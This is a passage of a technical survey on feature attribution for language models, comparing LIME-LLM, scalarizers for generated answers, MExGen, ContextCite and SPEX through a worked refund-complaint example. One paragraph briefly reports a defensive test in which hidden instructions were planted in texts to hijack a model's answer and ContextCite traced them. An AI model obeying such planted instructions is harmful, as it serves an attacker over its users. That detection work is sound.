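- **Neutral infill** asks for replacements that preserve the original prediction. If the mask hides "no longer" in the receipt sentence, the result might be "I do not have the receipt."
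- **Boundary infill** asks for replacements that push the prediction towards another class, such as "I still have the receipt." The prompt forbids synonyms for important hidden words, because the second model otherwise tends to choose them.

Mihaila and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 20 texts per explanation, ten of each kind. They run the classifier on these texts and fit a linear surrogate, giving more weight to texts that resemble the original in both wording and meaning.

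*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, also uses a language model to write the altered texts, but lets it paraphrase freely. Mihaila and colleagues object that a paraphrase can change syntax, tone and vocabulary at once, so the surrogate can't isolate the change that mattered.

The experiments tested the methods on BERT classifiers, using 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable. They included only texts the classifiers labelled correctly, and only unacceptable sentences from CoLA and hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain. The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a word in the human rationale (the words people marked as justifying the label) scores higher than a word outside it, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

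| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets. Mihaila and colleagues emphasise its improvement over LIME, from 34% on SST-2 to 135% on CoLA, and attribute LIME's low scores to broken text. That explanation is doubtful because broken text should push scores towards 0.5, not far below it. SHAP also removes tokens, yet it scored 0.544 on CoLA. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than LIME-LLM on both. LIME's attributions may have had the wrong sign, for example because they were computed for the opposite class.

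The advantage is smaller in the more informative comparisons, those with SHAP and integrated gradients. On 50 SST-2 sentences, the lead over integrated gradients is only 0.016. On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the top-scored words are correct, integrated gradients did better on SST-2 (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly better on HateXplain. LLiMe's HateXplain score means little because it produced no valid explanation for 86% of the posts, probably due to safety filters.

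### Whether LIME-LLM is faithful

Agreement with human rationales measures plausibility more than faithfulness, and LIME-LLM has several advantages on such a test. Boundary infill preferentially hides words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and then tries to change the prediction. The surrogate can therefore give those words high scores partly because the method selected them as likely to matter. Mihaila and colleagues also adjusted the prompts using example rationales, some written by a language model.

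The test rationales may not be independent either. Mihaila and colleagues describe them in the main text as human annotations, but according to the appendix, a language model drafted the rationales for SST-2 and CoLA and two people checked them. The model chosen for drafting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is from the same family as the model that filled the gaps. Mihaila and colleagues ran no separate test of faithfulness.

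The scores also depend on the mix of infills, because the surrogate treats both neutral and boundary replacements as the absence of the original phrase. Suppose the probability of REJECT is 0.92 for the original complaint, 0.90 when a neutral infill replaces "no longer" and 0.20 when a boundary infill does. The phrase would score about 0.02 with neutral infills alone, 0.72 with boundary infills alone and 0.37 with equal numbers of each.

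The scores also depend on how the second model fills gaps. With the classifiers unchanged, replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered the SST-2 score from 0.681 to 0.578, below that of integrated gradients. Using Gemini 3 Flash instead of Claude raised the HateXplain score from 0.627 to 0.659.

Each explanation took one call to the second model, with about 844 input tokens and 1,806 output tokens, which costs roughly two cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices. For the earlier 2,000-token prompt, 20 decisions by Claude Fable 5.2 would cost another 48 cents, while LIME's 1,000 perturbations cost $16. Each decision would cost 2.4 cents, compared with 1.6 cents for each LIME perturbation, because the filled-in texts are about as long as the original and LIME's perturbations keep only half of it on average.

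However, 20 texts provide little information. If the model returns only ACCEPT or REJECT, the earlier formula gives a standard error of up to 0.22 per score. If the complaint has more than 20 units, many sets of scores fit the results equally well, and the surrogate's penalty for large coefficients determines which set is chosen. Mihaila and colleagues did not test long texts or generative models.

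### Different explanations from repeated runs

Two runs of LIME on the same model and input can give different explanations because each run draws its own random masks. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 perturbations per run, and recorded the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared in every run.

Drawing more perturbations makes LIME's explanations vary less. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compared LIME's explanations of text classifiers at different sample sizes with those based on the default 5,000 perturbations. Larger samples made the explanations more similar to the default ones, with diminishing returns, and the paper advises against the 500 perturbations used in some earlier studies. But *BayLIME* (2020) points out that the obvious way to speed up LIME, querying the model less, makes the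 inconsistency worse.

Several methods from this period tried to make explanations more stable. S-LIME uses statistical tests to decide when it has enough perturbations, and BayLIME combines the samples with prior knowledge about the features. GLIME (2023) changes how LIME samples and weights perturbations, so fewer model calls go to texts that barely affect the fit. As Mihaila and colleagues note, such methods typically still remove tokens, so they can make an explanation more repeatable without making the altered texts more natural.

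Fixing the random seed also produces identical masks every time, but this only hides the variation. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that users can instead run LIME several times and calculate statistics on the results, which takes correspondingly more computation. Averaging over many texts can also hide the variation. In Mihaila and colleagues' tests, LIME's average scores varied by only a few thousandths across 30 seeds, but the explanations of individual texts could still have been unstable.

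*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measured how much leave-one-out's five top-scored tokens overlapped before and after small changes to the input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.89 for Llama 70B and 0.62 for BERT. On 180 BERT examples, LIME was less stable than leave-one-out, with an overlap of 0.51 compared with 0.55. Some of that gap may come from LIME's random masks, which leave-one-out doesn't use.

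For the kettle complaint, the retailer can remove this source of variation by using all 16 masks of the four sentences. Any remaining differences between runs would come from randomness in the model's answers.

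## Turning a generated answer into a number to explain

LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all explain a number, such as the probability of REJECT. Suppose the retailer has the model write to the customer instead, and the letter reads "We are unable to refund your kettle." The retailer still wants a score for each sentence of the complaint, but the model has returned text rather than a number. A scalarizer is a function that turns generated text into one number, which an attribution method can explain. The choice of scalarizer depends on the user's access to the model, and it can change which sentence gets the highest score.

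### Scoring the original answer again

A user who can read the model's probabilities for any text can keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely it is under each altered prompt. The model writes nothing new. The software feeds it the altered prompt followed by the original answer and reads off the probability of each answer token, given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product of these probabilities into a sum:

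log p(*y* | *x*) = log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

Suppose "unable" has a probability of 0.8 after "We are" when the prompt contains the full complaint, and 0.1 when the sentence about the receipt is missing. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, the sum of the log-probabilities falls by log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. This is the leave-one-out score of the sentence about the receipt, and it means the model is eight times as likely to write this letter when that sentence is present. The sentence about the fault would get a negative score if removing it made the letter more likely.

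In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) divide the sum of the token log probabilities by the number of tokens and call the result the Log Prob scalarizer. For a single answer, this only rescales the scores. Their method, MExGen, adapts LIME and Shapley values to generated text and uses a search procedure that reduces the number of model calls.

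The user can also score only part of the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the log-probabilities over any chosen stretch of a stored response. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy that masks all the tokens to be explained, then divides the difference between the two sums among those tokens. It works backwards through the network, as a gradient method does, but replaces each derivative with the slope between the two runs. In the earlier ReLU example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 2, so the slope is 1/2 and the attribution is 1, whereas the plain gradient gave 0. The scores keep their sign and satisfy completeness. On Qwen3-8B, the method did best on 10 of 13 tasks in a deletion test that re-scored the stored response. It requires full access to the model.

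Re-scoring an answer is difficult even through an API that returns log-probabilities, because the API normally gives them for the tokens the model has just generated. Without the receipt sentence, the model may begin "We are happy". To read the probability of "unable", the user has to place "We are" at the start of the answer, which some providers no longer allow, and then find "unable" among the alternatives. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that a short list of alternatives may not be enough, because an altered prompt can make the original answer very improbable. If "unable" is not among the 20 listed tokens and the last of them has a probability of 0.0001, the retailer knows only that the receipt's score is at least 9. A one-word verdict largely avoids this problem, since REJECT is likely to be among the first few alternatives.

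### Averaging over every possible token

Shilpika and colleagues also keep the response fixed, but they don't delete the token they want to score. Their attribution is the logarithm of a ratio:

*A* = log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with the token unknown) ]

As in input marginalization, the denominator is an average over every token *v* that could fill the gap. A generative model predicts only from left to right, so it does not directly provide the weights for this average. Shilpika and colleagues obtain them with Bayes' rule:

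P(*v* | text before and after) ∝ P(*v* | text before) × P(text after | text before, *v*)

A negative score means that the response would have been more likely, on average, with another token in that position. In one example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a garbled answer when given a short passage labelled "Passage" and a question about the year of a space launch. Part of the word "Passage" scored below zero, and the model gave a higher probability to a token that would turn the label into "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered coherently.

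The calculation runs the model once for every token in its vocabulary at every prompt position, so a 50-token prompt and a 128,000-token vocabulary would require 6.4 million runs. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. Their method usually matched or beat five others, including LIME, on four measures of faithfulness, but seven prompts are too few to establish a general advantage.

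### Comparing a new answer with the old one

With text-only access, the user has to let the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original. This asks what the model would have written instead, whereas re-scoring asks how likely the original answer would still have been. MExGen offers five scalarizers for this purpose:

- **Sim** converts each answer into a single list of numbers, an embedding of the whole text, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
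- **BERT** uses BERTScore, which embeds every token in its context, matches the tokens of one answer with those of the other and scores how well they match.
- **BART** gives the new answer to a second language model and measures how probable that model finds the original answer.
- **SUMM** does the same with a model trained to write summaries.
- **Log NLI** uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and takes the log-odds that the new answer follows from the original.

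These measures can disagree sharply about a paraphrase. To see how, compare entailment with a cruder measure, the share of the original letter's seven words that reappear in the new one. The letters and the entailment probabilities here are invented:

| Sentence removed | New letter | Shared words | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I bought the kettle on 3 March. | "Sorry, but this purchase does not qualify for a refund." | 0.14 | 0.97 |
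| I no longer have the receipt. | "We are happy to refund your kettle." | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The first new letter refuses the refund in different words, and the second grants it in nearly the same words. A leave-one-out score is 1 minus the similarity, so word overlap gives the purchase date 0.86 and the receipt 0.14, while entailment gives them 0.03 and 0.99. Embedding-based measures account for synonyms and should do better than word overlap on the first letter, but they could still score the second as very similar to the original.

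Entailment has a different weakness in that it can miss omissions. If the original letter had said "We are unable to refund your kettle because you have no receipt", a new letter without the reason would still follow from it, so the scalarizer's output would barely change. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore allow the user to test entailment in both directions and take the geometric mean of the two probabilities. With 0.97 in one direction and 0.30 in the other, the result is 0.54.

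Similarity scores also don't show the direction of a change. Removing a sentence can only reduce the new letter's similarity to the original or leave it unchanged, so no leave-one-out score can be negative. The retailer therefore could not learn from these scores that the sentence about the fault counted against the refusal. It could instead write a scalarizer for its own question, such as the probability a classifier assigns to the letter being a refusal. Goethals and colleagues used a comparable method to measure the tone of GPT-2's stories.

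A drop in similarity does not prove that the removed sentence mattered, because the answer may change after any edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes comparing the effect of a targeted edit with that of a benign edit, which changes nothing that should affect the answer. If removing the receipt sentence lowers the similarity to 0.70, but changing "I would like" to "I'd like" lowers it to 0.75, most of the first drop is probably not due to the loss of the receipt sentence. Sending the unchanged complaint again would show how much the letters vary at random.

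### How far the scalarizers agree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed attributions with each scalarizer and compared the resulting rankings of the input text. In one experiment, DistilBART summarised news articles. In the other, Flan-T5-Large answered questions about a paragraph. The table gives the average rank correlation between each text-only scalarizer and Log Prob, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship:

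| Scalarizer | Summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Sim | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Log NLI | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BART | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The text-only scalarizers agreed much better with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95 for summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 for question answering. Switching between them therefore changes the explanations less than switching from log-probabilities to text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe some text-only explanations as close to those from log-probabilities, but a correlation of 0.58 allows large differences in which phrases rank first.

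That doesn't show which ranking is right. In deletion tests, explanations usually did best when the test measured the change in output with the same scalarizer that had produced them. Log Prob did well whichever scalarizer the test used, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it when it is available. Among the text-only scalarizers, BERT came closest to Log Prob. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* also uses BERTScore to run LIME on a closed model, partly because its faithfulness tests use cosine similarity, which would have favored a version of LIME fitted to cosine similarity.

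Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine learning practitioners explanations of DistilBART's summaries. When they compared the text-only BERT explanations with the Log Prob ones, 57% thought BERT better explained how the model had produced the summary, and 35% chose Log Prob. These preferences are evidence that the BERT explanations were more plausible to people, but not that they were more faithful to the model.

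### Wasserstein distance in gSMILE

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, measure the difference between two answers with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. In the version for text, Word Mover's Distance, each word is a point in an embedding space, and the words of a text share a total weight of 1. Take the two-word answers "refund refused" and "repayment denied". If "refund" lies 0.4 from "repayment" and "refused" lies 0.2 from "denied", and no other pairing is cheaper, the distance is:

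0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

A paraphrase that uses synonyms therefore counts as a small change. But opposites such as "accepted" and "refused" can also lie close together, because they occur in similar contexts.

The rest of gSMILE follows LIME, with a linear surrogate that predicts how far the answer to an altered prompt is from the original answer. The weight of each altered prompt is exp(−(δ/σ)²), where δ is its Word Mover's Distance from the original prompt and σ is the kernel width. This weighting addresses one weakness of LIME's text software, which bases the weight only on how many words remain.

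Dehghani and colleagues define the output distance as the distance between the model's probability distributions over answers, but they calculate it from embeddings of the generated text, so gSMILE needs access only to text. They then shuffle the embeddings of the two outputs 100,000 times and exclude a perturbation if the shuffling could easily have produced its distance. This step is questionable because perturbations that barely change the answer are the evidence that the removed words don't matter, and excluding them could bias the scores. The shuffling also can't measure how much the model's answers vary by chance, because there is only one answer per prompt.

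The evidence for using Wasserstein distance instead of cosine similarity comes from a small test with GPT-3.5 and 30 perturbations. The surrogate explained 71% of the weighted variation in the output distance when Wasserstein distance was used for both prompts and answers, compared with 32% when cosine similarity was used for both. A good fit shows that the surrogate can predict this distance, but not that the distance captures the difference a user cares about. The fit also worsened with more perturbations, from 71% at 32 to 43% at 256. With 60 perturbations, the extra computation made gSMILE only 5% to 9% slower than LIME, because calls to the model take up most of the running time of both.

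### The five parts of an attribution question

The scalarizer is only one of the choices that determine a score. The tokens a language model has already generated are both its outputs and inputs to its later predictions. Nguyen argues that an attribution has no fixed meaning until the user specifies five things, which together make up an "attribution contract".

The example is a model that receives the instruction to translate "The dog is black." into French and writes "Le chien est noir." To find the English word that accounts for "noir", the user could specify:

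| Part | What the user specifies | Choice for "noir" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | Log-probability of "noir" |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | "Le chien est" |
| Output | The part of the answer to explain | "noir" |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | What can receive attribution | The tokens of the prompt |

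The generated tokens "Le chien est" stay in the model's input, but the method neither alters nor scores them. Integrated gradients then give most of the attribution to "black". If the method alters and scores the generated tokens too, most of the attribution goes to them, because they make an adjective likely to come next. That correctly answers the different question of what helped the model predict the next token. A third option is to explain the whole sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, while altering and scoring only the prompt.

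The generation process matters because some language models don't write from left to right. A diffusion model starts with a masked or noisy sequence and refines it in stages, so a user might ask at which stage the answer "Paris" became fixed when the model was asked for the capital of France. That question doesn't arise for a model that produces one token after another.

A faithfulness test has to follow the same specification as the attribution, altering only the eligible features and measuring the same score. If the attribution explains a fixed answer, the test should re-score that answer, because generating a new one would test a different claim.

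### How much the choices matter

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture-of-experts model on which integrated gradients failed to add up. It always picked the most probable token and wrote answers of at most 16 tokens. When every earlier token was eligible, the attribution was divided as follows, ignoring signs:

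- The model's own earlier tokens received 29%.
- The question received 25%.
- The system prompt, which holds general instructions, received 10%.
- Tokens that format the conversation received the other 36%, much of it on the marker that opens the text.

Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed and attributed only to the prompt. If this had merely removed their 29%, the ranking of the prompt tokens would have stayed the same. It changed considerably, as it also did when Nguyen explained a different score for the same token:

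| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Raw score or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Raw score or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Log-probability and probability can lead to different explanations, even though they always rise together, because they measure the size of a change differently. Suppose one sentence raises the probability of an answer from 0.0001 to 0.01, and a second sentence then raises it to 0.9. The contributions are nearly equal on the log scale, at 4.6 and 4.5, but they are 0.01 and 0.89 on the probability scale. Integrated gradients adds up many such steps between the baseline and the input, so the two scores can rank the tokens differently. The raw score differs from both because it ignores how strongly the model favours other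 tokens.

The experiment tested only integrated gradients on one model, and the method's numerical errors on that model may account for some of the disagreement. The exact correlations may therefore not hold for other models. Even so, the choice of score can change the ranking, so a report of attributions is incomplete if it doesn't say which score they explain.

### Attribution to the model's own words

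Nguyen describes a user whose model summarises a document and includes a fact that isn't in it. The user runs an attribution method on the false word, and the method can assign attribution to both the document and the preceding words of the summary. Most of it goes to the summary. The user concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error and that the model made it up from its own earlier text.

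Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The scores show which tokens helped predict the next one, and these usually include nearby words the model has just written. They don't show what led the model to write those words, which may well have been a passage in the document. A user who makes this mistake may adjust how the model generates text when the real problem is a confusing sentence in the source.

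Holding the summary so far fixed and attributing only to the document gives a better answer, but it can understate the prompt's role. Suppose the retailer's model writes "The customer has no proof of purchase, so the answer is REJECT." With everything before the last word fixed, removing the receipt sentence from the complaint might lower the probability of REJECT only from 0.99 to 0.97, because the fixed text still includes the statement that there is no proof of purchase. The score of 0.02 is correct for that specification, but the receipt sentence may be why the model wrote that statement.

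### Long reasoning before the answer

This problem gets worse when a model reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers. The 29% in Nguyen's experiment came from answers of at most 16 tokens, and a long reasoning trace could take a much larger share. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes this pattern in models that answer questions about images. The final prediction is attributed strongly to the reasoning tokens and weakly to the parts of the image that the reasoning drew on.

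One remedy is to follow the influence back through the reasoning, as the CAGE method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* does. It sets negative influences to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1. Treat the reasoning about the kettle as a single step, with these invented influences:

- The reasoning step takes 0.8 from the receipt sentence and 0.2 from the policy.
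- The verdict takes 0.9 from the reasoning step and 0.1 directly from "I would like my money back."

The receipt's total influence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the policy's is 0.18 and the request's is 0.10. A method that counted only direct influence from the prompt would give the receipt a score of zero and rank the request first. CAGE captures indirect influence, but it loses the sign of each influence and assumes that influence passes through the reasoning in fixed proportions.

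The software also has to divide the text into manageable units. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer separately. It splits the reasoning into steps at blank lines, which reasoning models tend to produce without being prompted to, and merges steps if needed so that there are at most 100.

Another remedy is to re-score the reasoning and the answer together, as Liang and colleagues do, but the reasoning can then affect the score much more than the verdict does. If removing a sentence lowers the log-probability of each of 2,000 reasoning tokens by 0.01, the total falls by 20. A drop in the probability of REJECT from 0.92 to 0.31 lowers it by only another 1.1. The resulting score mostly reflects how the sentence affected the wording of the reasoning. Users also can't re-score the reasoning if the provider doesn't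 return its full text.

The remaining option is to let the model reason afresh for every altered prompt and look only at the verdict. This captures all of a sentence's influence, whether direct or through the reasoning, and text-only access is enough. It costs more because the user pays for new reasoning on every call, and the verdicts vary at random. For the customer's appeal, it is probably still the best choice, since the customer wants to know about the decision and not the wording of the reasoning. The retailer's specification would then be:

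- **Score:** the share of REJECT verdicts in 50 runs.
- **Conditioning:** the policy and the instructions stay fixed, but the reasoning does not.
- **Output:** the verdict.
- **Process:** new reasoning followed by an answer on every run.
- **Eligible features:** the four sentences of the complaint.

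## Getting attributions from fewer queries

If the retailer runs every altered complaint 50 times, each extra perturbation adds 50 calls. Several methods alter the input and compare the outputs, as LIME does, but need far fewer perturbations.

Suppose another customer sends a longer complaint, with 15 sentences of 20 words each. To keep the comparison simple, assume at first that a single call measures the output accurately.

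### Larger units

The cheapest change is to score larger pieces of text:

| Units | Calls for leave-one-out | Calls for every subset |
|---|---|---|
| 15 sentences | 16 | 32,768 |
| 300 words | 301 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

If the policy and the complaint total 1,000 tokens, the input costs about 13 cents for 16 calls at Claude Fable 5.2's price, and about $262 for all 32,768 subsets.

The retailer loses detail within each sentence. If the first half of "I lost the receipt, but my bank statement shows the payment" raises the probability of REJECT by 0.3 and the second half lowers it by 0.3, the sentence scores zero, although both halves mattered.

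Sentences are also not always the most useful unit. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, divide programming prompts into parts that a developer would recognise, such as the task description or a single requirement. Their method, FeatureSHAP, has three components:

- **The splitter** divides the input. For written instructions, GPT-4.1 mini copies out the segments word for word, and the software checks that they join up to form the original text. For code, a parser separates a function's declaration from its main statements.
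- **The modifier** removes some of the parts.
- **The comparator** measures how similar the new output is to the original one. It uses BERTScore for text and CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and data flow, for code.

FeatureSHAP then estimates Shapley values from the similarities, so text-only access is enough. An input of 200 tokens might have only eight parts, which give 2⁸ = 256 subsets. The retailer could likewise split a complaint form into its fields. Five fields, such as the purchase date, the fault and the proof of purchase, give only 32 subsets.

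To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, into each prompt. They kept only the cases in which the model's output did not change. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence 1% to 5% of the total attribution on average, depending on the model and task, while random scores gave it 16% to 19%.

This test is easy because it only includes prompts whose output stays the same when the sentence is inserted, so leave-one-out would give the sentence a score of exactly zero. In a harder version, where the inserted text came from another prompt in the same dataset, FeatureSHAP averaged 0.9% to 3.5%. GPT-5 mini, which guessed each part's importance from the prompt and the output, averaged 1.4% to 3.1%.

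Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people, about 70% of them students. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, but participants could judge only whether the attribution scores looked right to them.

### Splitting only the important sentences

MExGen, the method for which Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed their scalarizers, recovers some of the lost detail. It scores the sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. To choose them, it rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

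rescaled score = 2 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1

A sentence is split only if its rescaled score reaches a threshold and is among the *k* highest. In the earlier example, the four sentences of the kettle complaint scored 0.03, −0.10, 0.60 and −0.01, which rescale to −0.63, −1, 1 and −0.74. With a threshold of 1/3, only the sentence about the receipt is split. The rule never splits the sentence with the most negative score, so the retailer would not learn which words about the fault helped the customer.

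Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried three ways of scoring *d* units, all with costs that grow in proportion to *d*:

- **Leave-one-out** takes *d* + 1 calls.
- **C-LIME** is a version of LIME that typically makes five or ten calls per unit and removes at most two or three units at a time. Its perturbations therefore stay close to the original text.
- **L-SHAP** calculates Shapley values among neighbouring units only. With one neighbour on each side, it needs 4*d* − 4 different versions of the input.

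For the 15-sentence complaint, leave-one-out takes 16 calls. Splitting the top sentence into its 20 words and removing each one takes 20 more, for a total of 36, compared with 301 for leave-one-out on every word. If the second stage instead uses C-LIME at five calls per unit, scoring the 20 words and the 14 other sentences takes 170 calls. The total is then 186, compared with 1,500 for C-LIME on every word.

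In deletion tests on summaries and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scored units until 20% of the tokens were gone and measured the area under the curve of the change in output. The main baseline was PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default method for text, which gives every token in a span the same score. Four of the eight combinations of model and dataset show the range of results (higher is better):

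| Model and dataset | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, XSUM summaries | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD questions | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations. Captum's version of LIME could run on only one of the combinations compared, DistilBART on XSUM, where C-LIME clearly beat it with the same units and the same number of calls.

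The most useful result for a retailer on a budget is that C-LIME never beat leave-one-out by more than about 4%, even though C-LIME's second stage used far more calls. With the larger models, that stage made as many calls as there were phrases or words in the whole text. On the 300-word complaint, this would bring the total to 316 calls, slightly more than removing every word in turn would take. The 36-call version therefore does almost as well on this test.

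MExGen works with text-only access, but if its first stage gives an important sentence a low score, it never examines the words in that sentence.

### ContextCite and sparse explanations

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of calls by assuming that only a few sentences affect any given statement in the answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Remove each sentence with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
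2. Compute the probability *p* of the original statement given what remains.
3. Convert *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), called the logit.
4. Repeat, then fit a linear surrogate with Lasso, which sets small coefficients to zero.

The logit helps because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, whereas a linear surrogate can predict any number. A fall in probability from 0.92 to 0.31 becomes a fall in the logit from 2.44 to −0.80. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives all perturbations equal weight.

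In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence text, and ContextCite explained the answer with 32 perturbations. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, but only two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, which makes the problem much easier.

A text of 98 sentences contains 98 × 97 / 2 = 4,753 pairs of sentences. If each perturbation ruled out half of the remaining pairs, about 12 perturbations would identify the pair that matters. Doubling the text to 196 sentences would raise the number of pairs to 19,110 but require only about two more perturbations. Real measurements don't halve the pairs this neatly, so the method needs more than this minimum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the required number grows in proportion to *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of sentences and *k*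 is the number that matter.

With 32 perturbations, the method matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of text similarity. The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on one summarisation dataset and two question-answering datasets. Texts in one of these datasets averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out needed about five times as many calls there.

A second test comes closer to checking the explanations against a known cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in texts to hijack the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of the 91 attacks that succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

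The method needs the probability of the original statement under each altered prompt, so it is as hard to run through an API as other methods that re-score a fixed answer. A retailer with text-only access could instead fit the surrogate to REJECT and ACCEPT answers, as with LIME. With 400 calls on the 15-sentence complaint, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.05, because every call provides information about every sentence. Leave-one-out would have only 25 calls for each version of the complaint, and its standard error could be as high as 0.14. However, the two methods measure different things, because random removal averages a sentence's effect over complaints that lack about half their text.

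ContextCite can score words as well as sentences, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear surrogate may be less accurate for words because words depend on one another more than sentences do. They recommend setting aside a few perturbations and checking how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on them.

### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose the customer writes "I no longer have the receipt" near the start of the complaint and "I can't find any proof of purchase" near the end. Either sentence is enough for the model to reject the complaint:

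| Sentences present | Probability of REJECT |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 |
| Only the first | 0.92 |
| Only the second | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.31 |

Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, because removing either one alone doesn't change the probability. A retailer who relied on those scores would conclude that the missing receipt was irrelevant, although removing both sentences lowers the probability by 0.61. If MExGen used leave-one-out for its first stage, it would also score both sentences at zero, and would then split some other sentence into words.

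Shapley values divide the effect equally. The first of the two sentences to join the input raises the probability by 0.61 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.305. A linear fit to the four probabilities with equal weights also gives each sentence 0.305, but it predicts the probabilities poorly:

| Sentences present | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| One | 0.92 | 0.77 |
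| Neither | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their surrogate to become less accurate when many sentences contain the same information. Each sentence's effect then depends on whether the others are present, and the surrogate cannot represent this because it adds up a separate score for each sentence.

Whether a method can detect the repetition depends on how it chooses its perturbations. Random removal deletes both sentences in a quarter of the perturbations, or about eight out of 32. If five sentences stated the same fact, it would delete all of them in only about one perturbation out of 32. C-LIME with a limit of two removals can delete both sentences, but only one of the complaint's 105 pairs of sentences is the right one. If three sentences stated the fact, C-LIME could never delete them all, and each would score about zero. L-SHAP with one neighbour on each side detects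 the repetition only if the two sentences are next to each other.

The retailer can also check by hand, grouping the sentences that make the same point and removing each group together. This takes one more call per group.

### Recovering interactions with SPEX

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not explain. For the two sentences about the receipt, it is:

0.92 − 0.92 − 0.92 + 0.31 = −0.61

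A negative interaction like this one means the sentences are at least partly redundant. A positive interaction means they have more effect together than separately, as "not" and "bad" do in the kettle review.

With 15 sentences there are 105 possible pairs, 455 triples and many larger groups. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the important groups without testing each one. They describe the model's outputs with a Fourier transform, which has one coefficient for every set *T* of units:

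F(*T*) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ over all masks *S* of (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| × *f*(*S*)

Here *f*(*S*) is the output when the software keeps the units in *S*, and |*S* ∩ *T*| is the number of those units that are also in *T*. In the receipt example, the coefficient for the empty set is the average output, 0.7675. The coefficients for the first sentence, the second sentence and the pair are all −0.1525. These four coefficients reproduce all four probabilities exactly, and multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of −0.61.

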